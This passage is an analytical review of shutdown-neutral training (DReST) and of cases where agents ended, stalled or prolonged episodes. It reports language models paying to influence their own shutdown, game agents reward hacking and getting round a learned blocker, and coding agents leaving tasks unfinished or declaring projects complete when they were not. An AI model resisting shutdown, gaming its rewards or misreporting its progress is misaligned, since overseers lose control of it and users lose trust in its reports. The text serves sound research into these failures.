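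Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward scheme to train this behaviour, called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories). The program groups runs into a series. On run i, it multiplies the agent's score by

λ^(n − (i−1)/k),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, and k is the number of possible lengths. The score itself is the share of the available reward that the agent collected, given the length it chose. Collecting 2 coins out of 2 in a short run therefore counts as much as collecting 5 out of 5 in a long one.

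With two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, the multiplier on the second run is 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that always chooses the same length and collects everything gets a total of 1.95 over two runs, while one that chooses at random gets 2.00 on average. An agent that remembered its earlier runs could do better by alternating, but one that can't remember them does best by choosing each length with equal probability. Because the discount applies to repeated choices and not to delay, the agent can still make long plans within a run.

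Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in gridworlds where the agent could lengthen the episode by delaying its own shutdown. They measured *usefulness*, which is how well the agent did for each episode length it chose, and *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent chooses all lengths equally often. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. Agents trained with DReST scored higher on usefulness than conventionally trained agents, by 11% when both used PPO and by 17% when both used A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that usefulness is measured relative to the length of the run. In the coin example, an agent that chooses both lengths equally often gets the maximum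 usefulness score while collecting 3.5 coins on average, although it would collect 5 by always choosing the long run.

The language models also faced a new situation, in which they could pay to influence when they would be shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that DReST training lowered the share of answers that influenced shutdown in all four models tested. The share was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models fine-tuned on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain.

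These falls suggest that the training carried over to a situation it didn't cover, but they don't show how close the models came to full neutrality. A fully neutral agent would never give up anything just to change when it was shut down. Neutrality also doesn't prevent other unwanted plans. In a run of exactly ten steps, the agent that tampers with its sensor at the start loses 1 point and gains 9, so an agent indifferent to the length of its runs still has a reason to tamper.

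## Reports of agents that ended, stalled or prolonged their episodes

Thornley and colleagues could measure how often their agents chose each run length because they designed the experiment to record it. Most other reports of agents that quit, stall or go round in circles describe a single agent that surprised its developers. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps a list of such surprises, and Mind Matters (2018) quotes several. In each, an agent met its stated objective without doing what the designer wanted. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because it leaves out agents that behaved as expected.

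The game and bicycle cases date from 1998 to 2017, while the reports on language models are from 2025 onwards and concern products that people were using.

### Dying to replay the first level

One entry on Krakovna's list describes an agent that kills itself at the end of level 1 "to avoid losing in level 2". The researchers who reported the case give a different reason from the one in the similar-sounding theorem of Martin and colleagues, in which an agent chooses death because every alternative is worth less than zero.

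Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained agents on Road Runner, an Atari game in which a bird flees a coyote and scores points for eating birdseed. By dying at a precise moment, an agent could repeat part of level 1, where it scored more points than on level 2. The reward was the game score divided by 100, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. Saunders and colleagues don't state whether losing a life ended the episode. But dying increases the agent's return only if that return includes points scored after the death, so the learner presumably treated death as an ordinary step.

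Discounting may have contributed to the trick. Each death uses up a life and brings the end of the game closer, but at γ = 0.99, points lost hundreds of steps later count for very little. Saunders and colleagues instead describe the trick as a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so an agent that has barely practised it earns little there. This explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the low value of level 2, but they did not test it by changing γ.

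The researchers tried to prevent the deaths by having a person watch the agent for 4.5 hours and block fatal moves. A neural network trained on the person's decisions then took over. After 16 million frames, the agent found a new version of the trick. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, and the network failed to block it. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the network's training data. With the retrained network, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame instead of 0.002.

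Not all of the deaths were deliberate in this sense. Before the agent found the new trick, its death rate rose several times while its score fell, which suggests ordinary failures. In another test, Saunders and colleagues let the agent die but penalised it by far more than it could earn in an episode. Dying was never worthwhile, yet the agent sometimes got stuck with a policy of dying quickly. A high death rate is therefore weak evidence that the objective favours death.

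The researchers identified a cause of a similar problem in the game Pong by changing the settings. The agent was supposed to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and they counted how often it tried to go there.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
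| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts became rarer only when learning stopped. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent kept forgetting the penalty as it trained on other experience. Without this comparison, an observer might have attributed the attempts to the reward or the discount.

### Pausing before a loss

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a program that paused Tetris just before losing and left it paused. The program used a recording of Murphy's own play to find combinations of numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise, then searched for button presses that made them rise further. It kept 40 candidate sequences of 50 to 800 frames each (up to about 13 seconds at 60 frames per second), carried out the most promising 10 frames and searched again. It was not a reinforcement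 learner and had no discount factor or designer-written reward.

The program could have paused because that put off a bad ending. Its search window moves forward with the game, like the horizon of Lattimore and Hutter's agent that never collects its reward, so pausing can keep the loss beyond the window indefinitely. Murphy reports that play became slightly more sensible as the screen filled up, and thinks this was probably because some candidate sequences now reached the end of the game.

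But the program's substitute for a reward may have favoured pausing anyway. Some numbers in a console's memory rise whatever the player does, such as frame counters and the current position in the music. Murphy found apparent frame counters among the objectives for Tetris. He suspects that paused states in Bubble Bobble looked like modest progress because the music position kept advancing. During development, waiting sometimes scored so well that every candidate sequence consisted of pressing no buttons, and he had to limit how much weight the program could give to any one pattern of button presses.

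In Bubble Bobble, pausing also seems to have given the search more time. On its last life, the program paused for about 1,000 frames until it found a good sequence, then resumed and killed three monsters. In Tetris, with the screen nearly full, there may have been no good sequence left to find. The program could pause in either game only because Murphy had pressed the start button to get through the menus, so that button was among the inputs it copied.

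Murphy also saw the program waste lives early in Bubble Bobble. He thinks losing a life looked like a fast way to reach the corner where the character reappears. The game continued after a death, so the program could use one to move the character, as in Road Runner.

### Circling instead of arriving

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress. The agent found a lagoon where it circled and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players. OpenAI doesn't give a discount factor or time limit.

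DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to the reward, treating the points for targets as shaping rewards that are not potential-based and so don't cancel out when the boat returns to where it started. OpenAI reports that the boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, which supports this explanation.

The rule for ending a race may still have mattered, because a boat that finishes can't score any more points in that race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race takes 50 seconds and earns 1,000 points, the lagoon earns 12 points per second, and each run lasts at most 100 seconds. If finishing ends the run, circling earns 1,200 points, 20% more than racing. If a new race starts immediately, the boat can finish two races and earn 2,000 points, so racing is better. OpenAI's figures don't show which situation the agent was in.

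In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the actions the agent actually takes. According to Krakovna's list, the agent earned rewards for staying upright and for moving towards the goal but lost nothing for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. The entry does not mention a discount factor or an ending rule.

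The missing penalty seems to have mattered more than any discount. Suppose a lap consists of ten steps towards the goal, earning 1 point each, followed by ten steps away from it. At γ = 0.99, the lap is worth 9.6 points if steps away carry no penalty and 0.9 points if each carries a penalty of 1 point. Without discounting, the values are 10 and 0.

However, the list also describes the circle as physically stable. An agent that has only just learned to balance might ride in circles because this is the easiest way to stay upright. Training it with a lower γ would not distinguish the two explanations well, since balancing also requires foresight.

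Another entry on the list describes a self-driving car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. The reward is enough to explain this behaviour, because spinning fast earns a reward on every step and even a myopic agent could prefer it.

### Language models that wrap up early

A language model's *context window* is the most text it can work with at once, including its instructions, its own output and the results from its tools. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Anthropic's new model, when used in the company's coding agent Devin, began summarising its progress and settled on fixes more quickly as its window filled up. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished although it had plenty of room. Its estimates of the remaining space were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition calls this behaviour "context anxiety".

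Cognition's engineers first told the model, at the beginning of the prompt, not to stop early. This was not enough, so they repeated the instructions at the end. They then enabled a context window of a million tokens but limited use to 200,000, and they report that the model behaved normally with this setting.

That change altered the apparent limit but not the amount of text the model could use. After 150,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is 75% full, while a million-token window is 15% full. If long inputs alone had caused the shortcuts, a larger window should not have helped. A discount during training doesn't explain the difference well either, because it would favour finishing quickly in both windows. This suggests the model was responding to how much room it appeared to have. But Cognition doesn't report how many tasks the model left unfinished under each setting, so the size of the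 effect is unknown.

Training with a hard limit could produce this response. Suppose an answer submitted now has a 60% chance of being right. Continuing raises that chance to 90% if the model has enough space left, but leads to certain failure if it doesn't. Continuing is better only if the chance of having enough space is above two-thirds. A model that follows this rule but underestimates its remaining space will stop too early, as a time-aware agent would if its clock ran fast.

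Cognition suspects that training taught Sonnet 4.5 to track how much of its context window is left, because the model ran many tools at once early in a session and became more cautious near the limit. But Cognition did not train the model, and its post doesn't give the training reward, the discount or how training handled runs that reached the limit. The model could also have picked up the habit from its training text, since people often summarise and finish hastily when they run out of space or time.

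In a post about agents that build software over several hours, Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.5 kept wrapping up early, even when the surrounding program replaced older parts of the session with a summary. The engineers therefore used resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty context window and a written handover from the previous one. This solved the problem but made the system slower, more complicated and more token-intensive.

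The engineers dropped the resets for a later model, Opus 4.5, and ran each project as one continuous session. The post describes the behaviour as largely removed, while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes it as gone. Neither post gives a rate for either model. The two models may differ in their training text, rewards and estimates of remaining space, so the improvement doesn't identify the cause.

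Agents can also stop early when most of their context window is unused. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's work on multi-session projects, describes later sessions in which an agent saw partly finished work and declared the whole project complete. The agent is more likely to have misjudged its progress than to have run short of space, since each session began with a fresh context window.

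### Reruns that could identify the cause

Changing γ is the obvious way to test an explanation based on discounting, but it also affects how well an agent learns, as the experiments on simulated robots showed. In most of these cases, changing something else would be more informative.

| Case | Change to make | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | Start some training runs on level 2 | If the agent stops dying on purpose, lack of practice was probably the cause |
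| Tetris | Remove every number that rises during a pause from the objective | If the program still pauses, avoiding the loss is a sufficient reason |
| Boat race | Start a new race as soon as the boat finishes | If the boat now finishes races, the ending rule mattered; if it still circles, the points for targets are the likelier cause |
| Bicycle | Charge as much for moving away as the agent earns for approaching | If it still circles, ease of balancing becomes the likelier explanation |
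| Sonnet 4.5 | Train a copy without penalising runs that reach the limit | If it still wraps up early, the penalty was not necessary for the behaviour |

Researchers could run the first four tests on simulators, repeating each with several random seeds to see how often the behaviour appears. Only Anthropic could run the last one, but outside developers could give the same model identical tasks with different stated limits and count how many it leaves unfinished. This would show how strongly the stated limit affects the model, but not whether the effect came from its rewards or its training text.
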